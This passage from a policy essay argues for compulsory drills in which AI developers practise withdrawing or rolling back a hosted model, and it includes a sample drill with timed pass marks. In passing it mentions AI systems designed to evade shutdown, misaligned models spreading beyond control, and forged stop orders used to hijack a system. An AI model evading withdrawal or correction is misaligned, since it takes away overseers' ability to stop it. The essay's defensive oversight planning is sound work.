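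A bank's testers only have to prove that they could have caused damage, without turning off the payment system, and they can stop if they endanger the service. A drill for withdrawing an AI model interferes with the service by design, so it needs tighter limits. Banking also has experienced testers, and its supervisors have extensive powers to demand information, which AI regulators mostly lack. Mehta adds that central banks can lend to banks in a crisis, but no authority has a comparable remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread. That makes preparation more important for AI, even though regulators would find it harder to check.

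### Objections and replies

Businesses that depend on a model will worry that drills could disrupt their work. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes such concerns about the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act. A drill can avoid most of the harm by moving a small share of requests to an older model and excluding hospitals and other essential users. Developers also retire old models on dates they announce in advance. A regulator could time one of these retirements and observe a complete withdrawal, resellers included, with almost no extra disruption to customers. However, most customers would have moved to a newer model by then, so the drill would not show how well they could cope with a sudden loss.

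Companies might also treat drills as a formality. Mehta sees a similar danger in regulation based on measurements, because companies can improve a score without reducing the risk, and impressive figures can give false assurance. An observer can make it harder for companies to go through a drill as a formality by choosing the date and the version to withdraw, and by recording results instead of checking paperwork. But even a properly earned pass would show only that a company can withdraw a model that does not resist. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. A regulator should therefore describe a pass as evidence that ordinary withdrawal works, and not certify the model as controllable.

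Published results could help attackers. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the findings of their exercises and share anonymised lessons among the companies. Secrecy makes sense for security weaknesses, but if everything were secret, customers and the public would be no better able to judge readiness than they are now. A regulator could publish how long each stage took and keep the technical details confidential. Knowing that a rollback takes ten hours would help an attacker much less than knowing which behaviour triggers an alarm.

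The stop procedure can become a weakness. Perez warns that a system can be hijacked if it obeys any plausible instruction to stop, so staff need a way to confirm who sent an order and whether the sender has the authority to give it. A drill could test this by including a forged order.

Cost is a weak objection to compulsory drills for the largest developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drill occupies 40 staff for two eight-hour days at $250 an hour each, or $160,000, and that outside observers cost another $340,000. The $500,000 total is 0.1 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a company. A small developer would find this much harder to pay, and Mehta warns that fixed compliance costs can protect large companies from competition. DORA deals with this by requiring the tests only of firms that the authorities select, and an AI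 law could do the same.

The most serious political objection is that drills would give governments practice at shutting down a company they dislike. Mehta lists several ways a powerful regulator could abuse its position, including retaliating against developers that fall out of political favour. This risk is real, as the June order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and one official justified it by complaining of the company's "recklessness". Even a drill system that began voluntarily could later come under the control of a less trustworthy government.

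A drill law would reduce this danger if it had the developer's own staff carry out the withdrawal, with an observer who can record but not command, so that the duty to practise gives officials no new power to issue orders. Congress could also limit how agencies use the information and make the law expire unless Congress renews it, both of which Mehta recommends. If a separate law does allow emergency orders, Perez argues that each order should give reasons, lapse after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming service. Officials could rehearse those steps too. The US government got two models taken offline in an evening without a drill law, so drills would add little to its existing power over a company that complies.

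Drills would do little about open-weight models, because nobody can switch off downloaded copies, as HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* notes. If the duty to hold drills covered only hosted models, a developer might even publish its weights to avoid it. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the duty to any copy the developer hosts, and by requiring a separate safety assessment before it publishes the weights of a model above the same threshold. Cloud companies could also practise finding and suspending large deployments of a named open model.

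Even with drills, developers would be unable to contain small copies that people run privately, so drills are most useful while a dangerous ability exists only in hosted models. For hacking skills, that period has recently lasted some months, which is long enough for software companies to fix many vulnerabilities if the developer can withdraw its model.

The objections to compulsory drills are better reasons to design the drills carefully than to leave them voluntary. It seems justified to require the largest developers to show they can withdraw a hosted model, starting with a voluntary pilot because nobody yet knows what time limit is reasonable.

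### An example of a rollback drill

The following drill is an illustration, and its pass marks are suggestions. A developer offers Version 2 of a model through its own app and three cloud companies, and still keeps Version 1. An observer from an independent body agrees on the rules with two executives, who tell nobody else at the company. Sometime in the next three months, the observer uses several hundred test accounts to make it look as though Version 2 has begun giving customers working instructions for cyberattacks. The instructions are harmless fakes.

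Staff have to notice the problem and decide what to do without knowing that it is a drill. Once they order a rollback, the executives tell them and limit the rollback to the test accounts and 2 per cent of ordinary requests on each of the four routes, which protects customers from a full withdrawal. At another point in the three months, the observer sends the duty team a forged government order.

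| Measure | What the observer records | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the first fake instructions until a member of staff sees an alert | 4 hours |
| Triage | Time until the duty leader has judged how serious the problem is | 30 minutes |
| Decision | Time until someone with authority orders a rollback | 1 hour |
| Execution | Time until Version 1 answers every request in the drill on all four routes | 12 hours |
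| Verification | Time until the developer confirms the rollback and the observer's checks agree | 2 hours |
| Forged order | Whether staff act on it | They refuse |
| Disclosure | Whether the regulator receives an accurate account, including any faults | Within 72 hours |

The 12-hour limit matches the one in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and OpenAI already aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its internal agents do something dangerous. A developer that barely met the first five limits would have an exposure time of 19.5 hours. Based on the earlier estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback would have missed the limits for detection, decision and execution.

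To check the rollback, the observer could choose 300 questions that the two versions answer differently and send them through each route at random times. If Version 2 were still answering 1 per cent of requests on a route, the chance of all 300 questions missing it would be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Questions from outside can't reach a copy that only staff use, so the observer would also compare the developer's list of running versions with records from the machines.

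Moving 2 per cent of requests to Version 1 doesn't prove that it could handle all of them. The developer would have to show separately that it had enough computing capacity, or run a larger test at a quiet time. It would also need evidence that Version 1 was safe. *AI Security Priorities* calls for tools that can roll a system back to "known-safe checkpoints", so somebody must first establish which versions are safe.

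A developer that missed a pass mark would have four months to fix the fault and repeat the drill, the period the NRC allows for serious deficiencies. If it failed again, the regulator could bar it from releasing a more capable model until it passed. The ban would not interrupt service to existing customers, but it would give the developer a strong commercial reason to make the procedure work.
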